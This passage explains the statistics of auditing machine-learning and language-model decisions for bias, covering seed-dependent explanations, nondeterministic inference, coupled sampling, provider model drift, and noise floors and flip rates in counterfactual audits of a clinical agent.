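Averaging more outputs from one model won't show whether another model trained the same way would have the same explanation. Training usually involves random choices too, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a random seed determines them.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained small neural networks to classify texts such as film reviews and clinical notes, using ten models per task that differed only in their seeds. They explained the models' decisions with attention weights, gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each word) and LIME. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between models. In one example, two models classified the same text correctly and with high confidence, but their attention weights highlighted completely different words. They repeated the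 attention analysis with 100 seeds on three datasets and saw similar patterns.

LIME's random sampling may account for part of the disagreement between its explanations. Attention weights and gradients need no random sampling after training, so their differences must come from the models. The explanations could still be right, because a film review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, and two equally accurate models may rely on different ones.

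Hwang and colleagues measured how much each source contributes by changing the training seed while keeping the explanation settings fixed, then changing the background data while keeping the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, while recomputing the explanation with different background data caused more on two with about 45,000 each. So an auditor can't assume that either source is negligible. If the bank retrains its risk model, its old explanations may no longer apply, even if the new model is just as accurate.

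Larger features can make explanations steadier. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) found that scores for whole sentences agreed better than scores for single tokens, both between models trained from different starting weights and between repeated SHAP runs on one model. One reason is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the same number of model runs covers a larger share of the possible subsets. But a sentence score can't show the bank's auditor the effect of the word "Lebanese" separately from the rest of the clerk's note.

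### Measuring the noise before reading a difference

An auditor who changes an input and sees a different explanation needs to know how much the explanation would have changed anyway. Patel (2026) began by measuring this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a comparison of KernelSHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced people's exact ages with rounded ones to see whether the score that each method gave to age changed. With three age groups of equal width, for example, every age under about 41 became 29.

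Patel used each person's exact age to explain the predictions for 120 people, and repeated this several times with different seeds. The typical change in the age score between these runs is the seed-noise floor. For each method, the table shows the typical change in the age score after rounding the ages, divided by that method's floor.

| Age groups | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
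| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change was above the floor in all six cases, but LIME's was in only two. Without the floor, a researcher could have reported all six LIME results as effects of rounding. The ranking of features hardly changed with either method, and the top three were typically the same before and after rounding.

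On a common scale, LIME's noise was about five times KernelSHAP's, and noise that high can hide a real change, so LIME's low ratios don't make it the more reliable method. KernelSHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault, because the forest received different ages and some of its predictions changed. The sizes of these effects may be specific to this dataset, feature and type of model.

Rounding may have had an effect even where the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seed for the exact and rounded ages, so much of the random variation cancelled out of that comparison, whereas the floor came from runs with different seeds. LIME's ratio of 0.06 means the effect is far too small to see by comparing two ordinary LIME runs, though a researcher who controls the seed might still detect it.

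Patel's forest was deterministic, so rerunning the explanation method captured all the noise. For the bank's language-model monitor, the auditor must also generate new outputs for each rerun. If the software reuses cached outputs, an exact Shapley calculation will give identical scores every time, so the noise floor will appear to be zero.

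## Identical requests with different answers

Most commercial language model services sometimes give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero, when the model makes no random draws. The answers differ because the computed probabilities change slightly from one request to the next.

### Why the arithmetic changes

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the logits.

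In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of additions changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several people's requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many there are. The same batch would produce the same results again, but users control only their own requests, not how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel cores, which finish their work at unpredictable times. That explanation is mostly wrong, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave the same result to the last bit.

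The company, an AI developer, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Besides batching, the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found.

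### Near-ties and long answers

At temperature zero, a tiny change in the logits changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's preferred next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts when each text was processed alone and when the texts were processed in batches of 32. The preferred token differed at 62 points, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true at only 4.3% of points overall. Processing the texts alone a second time gave the same preferred token at every point, so batching caused all 62 changes.

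That rate is negligible for one token but not for a long answer. If every token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of at least one change. After a change, the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model's answers with and without other traffic on the server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs hardly matched again. So a monitor that replies with one word is much less exposed to this variation than one that writes out its reasons before the verdict.

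Deleting an item in a leave-one-out test also shortens the prompt, which may affect how much the output varies between identical runs. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching disturbed more than half of the steps in texts of 256 tokens and none in texts of 512. The pattern may be specific to that model and chip. Still, an auditor who reruns only the full file could see no variation and wrongly assume that the shortened file is equally stable.

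### Which probabilities move most

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured token probabilities while running questions through four open models 50 times each, alongside varying other questions, on four types of chip. About 90% of the probabilities hardly changed, and about 1% varied by as much as 0.05. Most of the measured tokens had almost no chance of being chosen, however, so these overall figures are a poor guide to how much probabilities vary when the choice between tokens is close. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 barely changed.

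The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two possible tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p)δ

A change of 0.05 moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.512, but moves 0.99 only to 0.9905.

The bank's monitor, with flag probabilities of 0.62 and 0.50, is in the sensitive range. Scoring a fixed answer avoids sampling noise but not these small shifts. They usually wouldn't hide an effect of 12 points, but they might hide an effect of one point. The auditor should repeat both passes several times before trusting a small difference. Alternating the two files also helps, because if one runs at midday and the other at night, a difference in server load could look like an effect of nationality.

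### How often a rerun changes the result

The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision differs between two conditions. The flip rate between reruns of an unchanged input is called the instability floor. An ablation's flip rate has to exceed this floor before the auditor can treat it as evidence that the ablation affected decisions.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured how much results varied between reruns at temperature zero through two commercial services. They gave three models 150 tasks that require calling a software tool with the right arguments, and ran each task ten times. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks had both right and wrong results across the ten runs. The team also changed the prompts in four ways that kept their meaning, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools.

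Chen and colleagues report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But they measured rewording on single tasks and rerunning on a score averaged over 150 tasks, and averaging alone makes the variation about 12 times smaller. Their tables allow a fairer comparison. Each task is either right or wrong, so squaring the standard deviation of the difference between two runs gives approximately the flip rate.

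| Model | Tasks that ever changed in ten reruns | Flip rate between two reruns | Typical flip rate between two rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.7% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this basis, rewording mattered much more than rerunning for the smaller Llama, somewhat more for Gemini and no more for the larger Llama. Most of this did not show in average accuracy. The larger Llama scored about 82% with every wording, although its results on some tasks changed.

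These figures come from short, structured outputs, and a monitor that writes long explanations could easily vary more between identical runs. Even when reruns rarely differ, a result that changes after the nationality line is deleted may have changed because of the wording rather than the missing information. With the smaller Llama, a harmless change of wording flipped about 20 times as many results as a rerun did.

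### Earlier requests can affect later ones

Many servers reuse stored results when a prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, as Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT does. Reuse should not change the answer, but it can change the order in which numbers are added, which can affect rounding.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 tasks, each of which took about ten requests. The server handled one request at a time, at temperature zero, so batching could not affect the results. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and reported probability. With reuse, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model diverged in 37.4% of the tasks. Compressing the model's weights from 16 bits to four, a common way to save memory, raised this to 82.5%. A single short request would diverge less often, because these tasks gave a small difference many chances to grow.

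When the experimenters restored the stored results to the same state before each request, the answers repeated exactly, so the variation depended on earlier requests and was not random. On a set of school mathematics problems, reusing stored results made some answers right and others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

Each of the five shortened files is identical to the full file up to the missing item. If the auditor always runs the full file first, the server may compute that shared opening afresh for the full file and reuse the result for the others. Turning reuse off prevents this. If the service doesn't allow that, varying the order of the files at least stops the effect from always skewing the comparison between full and shortened files in the same direction.

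### Making the server repeatable

The most direct remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires new versions of its kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. When Thinking Machines Lab used these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical.

The new kernels are slower, though. In another test, the company generated 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model, which took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with an improved version of the new kernels, a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34.35% slowdown for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Making one request repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. When Gond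 and colleagues did this for one of eleven simultaneous requests in SGLang, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, applies the extra work only to requests that need it:

1. It generates a few dozen tokens in the fast, ordinary way.
2. It processes them again in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
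3. If the second pass agrees, it keeps the tokens. Otherwise it keeps those before the first disagreement, takes the next token from the second pass and discards the rest.

LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one of the eleven requests had to be repeatable. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens in any test.

Higher precision also helps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes in 32,640 steps with 32-bit arithmetic, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. They also fine-tuned a model to separate its top two tokens more clearly. This reduced the share of mathematics answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Fine-tuning is no use for an audit, because it produces a different model from the one the bank uses.

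All of these remedies require control of the server or the model, and they solve only part of the auditor's problem. If FLAG and CLEAR are nearly tied, deleting almost any line could change the verdict, and on a repeatable server that change would appear in every run. The change would be reproducible but still weak evidence that nationality matters.

### Using the same random numbers twice

Repeatable arithmetic also lets researchers compare two prompts at a normal temperature using the same random numbers, a method called coupled sampling. It leaves each prompt's output probabilities unchanged and removes differences caused by using different random numbers for the two prompts.

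The Gumbel-max rule is one way to do it. As Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain, software can draw a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest total:

chosen token = the token j with the largest zⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the token's logit and uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, and the rule chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability.

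In the bank's case, suppose CLEAR always has a logit of 0 and FLAG has a logit of 0.5 with the nationality and 0 without it. At a temperature of 1, this gives the familiar flag probabilities of 0.62 and 0.50. Three pairs of coupled runs might look like this:

| Noise for FLAG | Noise for CLEAR | Totals with nationality (FLAG, CLEAR) | Totals without nationality (FLAG, CLEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.2 | 2.0, −0.2: FLAG | 1.5, −0.2: FLAG |
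| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4: FLAG | 0.1, 0.4: CLEAR |
| −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1, 0.9: CLEAR | −0.6, 0.9: CLEAR |

The verdict changes only when CLEAR's noise exceeds FLAG's by less than 0.5. This happens in about 12% of pairs, and the change is always from FLAG to CLEAR. With independent random numbers, the verdicts would differ in half of the pairs, and most of those differences would be due to chance.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give the general formula for the saving. If A and B are the two outputs,

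Var(A − B, independent) = Var(A − B, coupled) + 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is the one under coupling. Coupling therefore helps when the same noise tends to push both outputs in the same direction. For the bank, the variance falls from about 0.49 to 0.11, so around 220 coupled pairs are as precise as 1,000 independent ones.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that coupling always reduces the variance when there are two possible one-token answers and the sampler has a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, this means that a sampler that chose a token would choose it again with the same noise if that token became more likely. In their comparisons of different models on standard tests, coupling reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The proof also applies to comparisons of two prompts, since it depends only on the two sets of probabilities, but the 75% reduction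 may not carry over. In longer answers, coupling becomes less useful once the texts diverge, because the same noise then applies to different choices.

Coupling also gives an estimate of the chance that this particular flag depended on the nationality, but the estimate depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Ordinary reruns only place the chance between 19% and 81%. Under the Gumbel-max rule, 12 of every 62 flags disappear, so the chance is 19%. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two samplers with identical probabilities can still give different results for what would have happened in a particular run. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it has a long history in models of human choice. Chatzi and colleagues, whose work Corvelo Benz and colleagues built on, use a similar model of the sampler to study how an answer would have continued if one of its tokens had been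 different.

If the bank's software samples this way and has kept its random numbers, the auditor can use them to rerun the request that produced the flag, with the nationality removed. If it hasn't kept them, Ravfogel and colleagues' method draws random numbers that could have produced the original text and uses those to generate alternatives.

Coupling is hard through a commercial interface because the auditor would have to set the random numbers, and the server would have to use them the same way for both requests. Gond and colleagues note that a standard sampling function can give varying results when requests share a batch. SGLang's repeatable mode replaces that function with one that computes Gumbel noise from a seed. Chen and colleagues, who worked only through commercial services, had to leave aside questions that require controlled seeds or token probabilities. An auditor who can't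 control the random numbers has to use independent runs, and needs many more of them.

### The same model name a year later

Over a longer period, the provider may change how it runs the model or replace it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied this by running the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all.

Each call gave a language model a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder. The model decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. In the main test, every call used the same pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each name suggested one of two genders and one of six origins, with three names for each combination. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries. This made 216 profiles,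 and Facchini ran each one 25 times per model.

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. The prompts had not changed at all. The table gives some of that model's biases in standard deviations of the investment amount. A positive number means the model gave more to the first group.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
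|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French or white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). When every call was treated as independent, four of the individual changes were significant, including the drop for French names. But each origin had only six names, and more calls with the same names can't show whether other names would give the same result. After allowing for this and for testing nine effects, Facchini found no single change significant, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any particular one.

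The cause is also unclear. OpenAI may have changed its infrastructure or default settings, or replaced the model without changing its name. The records from 2025 don't include the model name the server returned, so Facchini relied on the saved code to identify the model.

Facchini used the October run to measure how much a model varies over a few weeks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. Its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, under the same model name and settings. This increase remained significant after correction and was larger than GPT-4.1's change over a year. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether it was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs. That uncertainty weakens any claim that GPT-4.1's biases drifted steadily over the year.

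### When a new model takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor. The pattern of biases differed in all four cases, but three of the comparisons span a year, so the passage of time could explain part of the difference. The two OpenAI models were the only pair Facchini tested on the same day. The newer one gave founders from elite universities an average of 24,987 euros more than other founders, compared with 12,966 euros more for the older one. This difference was not significant after correction.

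DeepSeek's models changed most. The older one funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the newer one 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from 30,435 euros to 9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Measuring a gap in standard deviations can mislead when one model's outputs vary more than another's. Between Mistral's older and newer models, the elite advantage fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, because the newer model's investments varied much less.

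The direction of the preference was more stable than its size. Elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the main pitch. When Facchini tested six models on six pitches, the advantage was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from one OpenAI model. An old audit may therefore still be a useful warning about the kind of bias to look for, but not a reliable estimate of its current strength.

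### Why more runs on one day don't help

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its explanations, and a change by the provider raises the same problem without the user's knowledge. If the effect of nationality varies between dates with variance τ², and n runs on one date have a sampling variance of σ²/n, then the error in using that day's result for another date has a variance of at least

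τ² + σ²/n

More runs shrink only the second term. A single day's results can't provide an estimate of τ², because they all come from the same date.

Suppose the auditor runs each version of the customer's file 10,000 times in January and finds an effect of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the provider changes the model in March and the effect falls to 3 points, the January result is still correct for the January model. Another 10,000 runs in January would have made the result more precise but no more useful for March. Coupled sampling and a repeatable server have the same limitation.

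This matters because audits often have to remain valid for a long time. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year. None of the notice periods Facchini found in providers' documents was as long as a year, and providers did not always keep to them. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1, although its stated period was six months.

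Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. But this record depends on what the server reports. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in its online changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini therefore also wants providers to state in every response which model version produced it. Even that may not be enough, since the server returned the same model name for Claude Fable 5.1 in September and October, and Facchini discovered the change in Claude's preferences only by rerunning the same profiles.

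## Separating bias from noise in a clinical agent

A counterfactual audit tests for bias by changing only a personal attribute, such as a patient's stated race, and comparing the decisions. Auditors of medical AI often report the result as a flip rate, the share of decisions that change. This rate means little without an instability floor, the rate at which decisions change when the same input is run again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) measured that floor for a clinical agent, a language model that makes several decisions about a patient in sequence. The paper also derives the limited conclusions an auditor can draw from comparing the two rates.

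### Ten reruns of sixteen cases

The agent works through invented patient cases. It judges how urgent a case is and orders tests, for which the software returns fixed results. It then decides whether to admit the patient or send them to intensive care, prescribes drugs and writes up the case. The whole process takes five calls to the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 cases ten times with the same patient description and recorded whether the agent took each of six actions.

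Ten runs of a case form 45 pairs, so 16 cases and six actions give 4,320 comparisons between runs of the same case. In 374 of them, or 8.7%, the agent took the action in one run but not the other. This rate is the instability floor of the main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% intervals in the table come from resampling the 16 cases.

| Action | Instability floor | 95% interval |
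|---|---|---|
| Send to intensive care | 2.2% | 0–6.7% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 0–6.2% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0–16.7% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0–17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 5.1–24.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% | 6.4–29.6% |

An auditor needs a separate noise floor for each action, because a flip rate of 10% would be well above the floor for intensive care and well below the floor for admission.

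The floor also varies widely between patients. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, all ten runs agreed. In the other 21, a pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The 8.7% figure averages over both groups, so it doesn't describe either one well.

The highest figure in the table is hard to interpret because the prompt asks whether to advise caution with controlled substances but gives no criteria, such as signs of drug misuse or a rule about earlier prescriptions. The variation may reflect uncertainty about the patient or different interpretations of the question from one run to the next. Bellibatlu and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Without this action, the overall floor falls to 6.8%. An auditor who finds a high floor should check the definition of the action before attributing the floor to the model's randomness.

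Sixteen cases is also a small sample. An earlier test with four cases gave a floor of 13.6% and ranked the actions differently. When the team took the 16 cases in random order, the floor was 3.9% for the first four, 6.2% for the first eight, 9.4% for the first twelve and 8.7% for all sixteen. The overall figure stays between 8.0% and 9.2% when any single case is removed, but the order of the actions in the middle of the table could easily change with other cases.

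### Other models and settings

The team repeated the measurement on five more models. They also set the temperature to zero for four models that ran on their own computer, but the service for the two Claude models did not offer that setting.

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature zero | Floor with five-run majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | – | – |
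| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | – | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

The two smallest models whose size is known, at 4 and 3.8 billion parameters, have the lowest and highest floors. Size therefore doesn't predict the floor here, and an auditor can't reuse a floor measured on a similar model. The models' default settings also differ, which may account for part of the spread.

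Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement for three of the four local models. It only lowered the floor from 10.0% to 2.4% for a seventh model, gpt-oss-20b, which the team accessed through a commercial service. The remaining disagreement probably comes from the batching and rounding effects described in the previous section.

An auditor should still test the agent at the temperature the hospital uses, since a lower one can exaggerate or hide an effect, as with the bank's monitor. A noise floor of zero doesn't show that the agent is fair, since it could treat two groups differently in the same way every time.

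An auditor can also reduce the noise by majority voting, running the agent five times and taking the more common decision. To measure the floor with voting, Bellibatlu and colleagues split each case's ten runs into two groups of five, compared the groups' majority decisions, and averaged over all 126 possible splits. For Claude Haiku, the floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% interval: 18% to 64%).

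Majority voting works well only when the agent strongly favors one choice. If the agent takes an action 10% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two five-run majority votes disagree less than 2% of the time. If it takes the action 40% of the time, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%, and at 50% voting doesn't reduce it at all.

Voting also changes the size of the effect being measured. A rise from 30% to 40% in single runs becomes a rise from 16% to 32% in five-run majorities, but a rise from 5% to 10% becomes one from 0.1% to 0.9%. An auditor who votes could therefore miss a doubling in the rate of a rare action. The audit describes the system in use only if the hospital also runs the agent five times and takes the majority.

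### The flip rate an auditor should expect

Suppose the agent takes an action with probability p for the original patient and q after the auditor changes the patient's race. The auditor runs each version once, with independent random draws. The decisions differ if the agent acts only in the first run, which has probability p(1 − q), or only in the second, which has probability q(1 − p). The expected flip rate is therefore

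p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the original version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the changed version with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the two floors, and their average is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². So

expected flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

If race has no effect, p equals q and the expected flip rate equals the floor. Any effect of race raises the expected flip rate above the floor by only the square of that effect, (p − q)².

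| p (original) | q (race changed) | Floor of the original | Average floor | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When race raises the probability of an action from 0.30 to 0.40, one patient in ten gets a different decision because of it, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor. Similarly, the bank monitor's flag probabilities of 0.62 and 0.50 differ by 12 points, but its flip rate of 50% is only 1.4 points above the average floor of 48.6%.

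Measuring the floor only for the original patient can hide a real change in the agent's behavior, though many auditors would do it because it takes half the work. In the third row, the rise from 0.70 to 0.80 makes the agent more consistent, so the flip rate of 0.38 is lower than the original floor of 0.42. In the last row, the agent goes from acting half the time to acting every time, yet the flip rate equals the original floor.

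A flip rate clearly above the average floor is still evidence of an effect, but a rate within the floor does not show that the agent is fair. An auditor who reports such a rate as evidence of no bias could be approving an agent with a large bias.

A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily the raw counts can mislead. The team ran four cases once per condition, which gave 24 decisions to compare. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, flipped six decisions, but repeating the original prompt flipped five, so the six flips are weak evidence of bias. Changing only the insurance of the original White male patient flipped none, which is no better evidence of fairness. The conditions also differed in more than the patient's description, because the model refused one of the original prompts and the team reworded only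 that one. The team draws no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

For a full audit, they recommend measuring the floor for each action under both conditions, with the runs of the two conditions in random order. They also recommend testing the direction of the flips, which a flip rate does not measure.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test relies on the fact that, if race has no effect, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The auditor runs each case once per condition, ignores the cases where both decisions agree, and counts the flips in each direction. Without an effect, the two counts should resemble heads and tails from a fair coin. This holds however many flips noise produces, so the auditor doesn't need to know the noise floor.

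*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates the calculation with 21 children whom doctors tested for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Thirteen had the same result both times, seven had the condition only afterwards, and one had it only before. There are three common ways to calculate a p-value from these counts.

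- The exact version asks how often eight coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1. The answer is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070.
- The approximate version divides the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. Here (7 − 1)/√8 is 2.12, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.034.
- The mid-p version takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed count, 8/256. The result is 0.039.

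The exact version is too cautious because eight tosses have only a few possible outcomes. A test at the 5% level may give a false alarm up to 5% of the time, but in 88% of the 9,595 scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues examined, the exact version gave one less than 3% of the time. This caution makes it miss real effects. In the same scenarios, the mid-p version detected more effects and its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend it.

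Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact version of the test, which needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. With 16 cases and a noise floor of 8.7%, noise produces about 1.4 flips per action and a modest effect adds few more, so an audit of that size is almost certain to find no significant effect.

They simulated larger audits using the action rates they had measured for Claude Haiku. In one version, changing the patient's description raised the probability of the action by 10 points in every case where there was room for it to rise. In the other, the change raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest. The table shows how often the exact test detected an effect.

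| Cases | Effect in one direction | Effects in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The overall flip rate was about 12% in both versions. With 300 cases, the test nearly always detects an effect in one direction but almost always misses effects that cancel out. For example, an agent could plausibly prescribe opioids more often to Black patients with sickle cell disease and less often to Black patients with back pain. Adding more cases in the same mix won't reveal this, so the auditor has to run individual cases many times.

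### How many runs one patient needs

For a single case, the auditor compares two rates, each from n independent runs. The number of runs per condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 353 runs per condition.

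The agent makes five model calls per run, so this comes to about 3,500 calls for one patient and one change of race. The entire measurement of Claude Haiku's floor took 800 calls. To detect a smaller rise, from 0.30 to 0.35, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 runs per condition. Ten runs per condition, the number used for most of the floors above, would reliably detect only a difference of more than about 50 percentage points in a single case.

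Counting flips would take far more runs. The flip rate for probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 is 0.46, and the average floor is 0.45. An auditor who counted flips in separate pairs of runs would need more than 19,000 pairs to distinguish the two rates, even if they knew the floor exactly.

If the agent made a single yes-or-no decision and the coupling described in the previous section worked perfectly, the decisions would differ in only 10% of pairs, always in the same direction. The variance of the difference would fall from 0.45 to 0.09, and the number of runs needed per condition would fall to about 71. The reduction will usually be smaller for an agent that writes longer answers over five steps.

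An auditor who tests sixteen patients separately on six actions runs 96 tests, and at the 5% level nearly five of them could be significant by chance. Correcting for this requires even more runs. It is usually better to start with many cases and a signed test, and to save the long series of reruns for patients or conditions where there is a specific reason to suspect an effect.

### Paired seeds in an audit of pain treatment

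Young and Matthews reported floors and the smallest effects they could detect alongside their results in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). They gave language models descriptions of patients in pain and asked for a severity rating and a decision about opioids. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and they compared the other seven with the White man. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name. The audit covered 58,080 responses from 24 configurations of 17 models.

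Both patients in a comparison shared the same random seed whenever the service allowed it. This table shows how often four models' decisions to recommend a strong opioid changed when the prompt stated race and sex.

| Model | Same patient, different seeds (floor) | Different patient, different seeds | Different patient, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
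| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The fair comparison is between the floor and the middle column, which Young and Matthews also report, because the derivation above assumes independent runs. The floor includes differences in random numbers from different seeds, but the last column doesn't, so comparing those two would make changing the patient seem to matter less than changing nothing. Patel's comparison of exact and rounded ages had the same mismatch.

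The middle column is slightly higher than the floor for all four models. For Gemma, the excess is 1.4 points. Because the excess reflects the square of the effect, shifts of about 12 points per case, in either direction, could produce it. With only six cases, chance could also produce it, so the excess doesn't show whether there is a bias.

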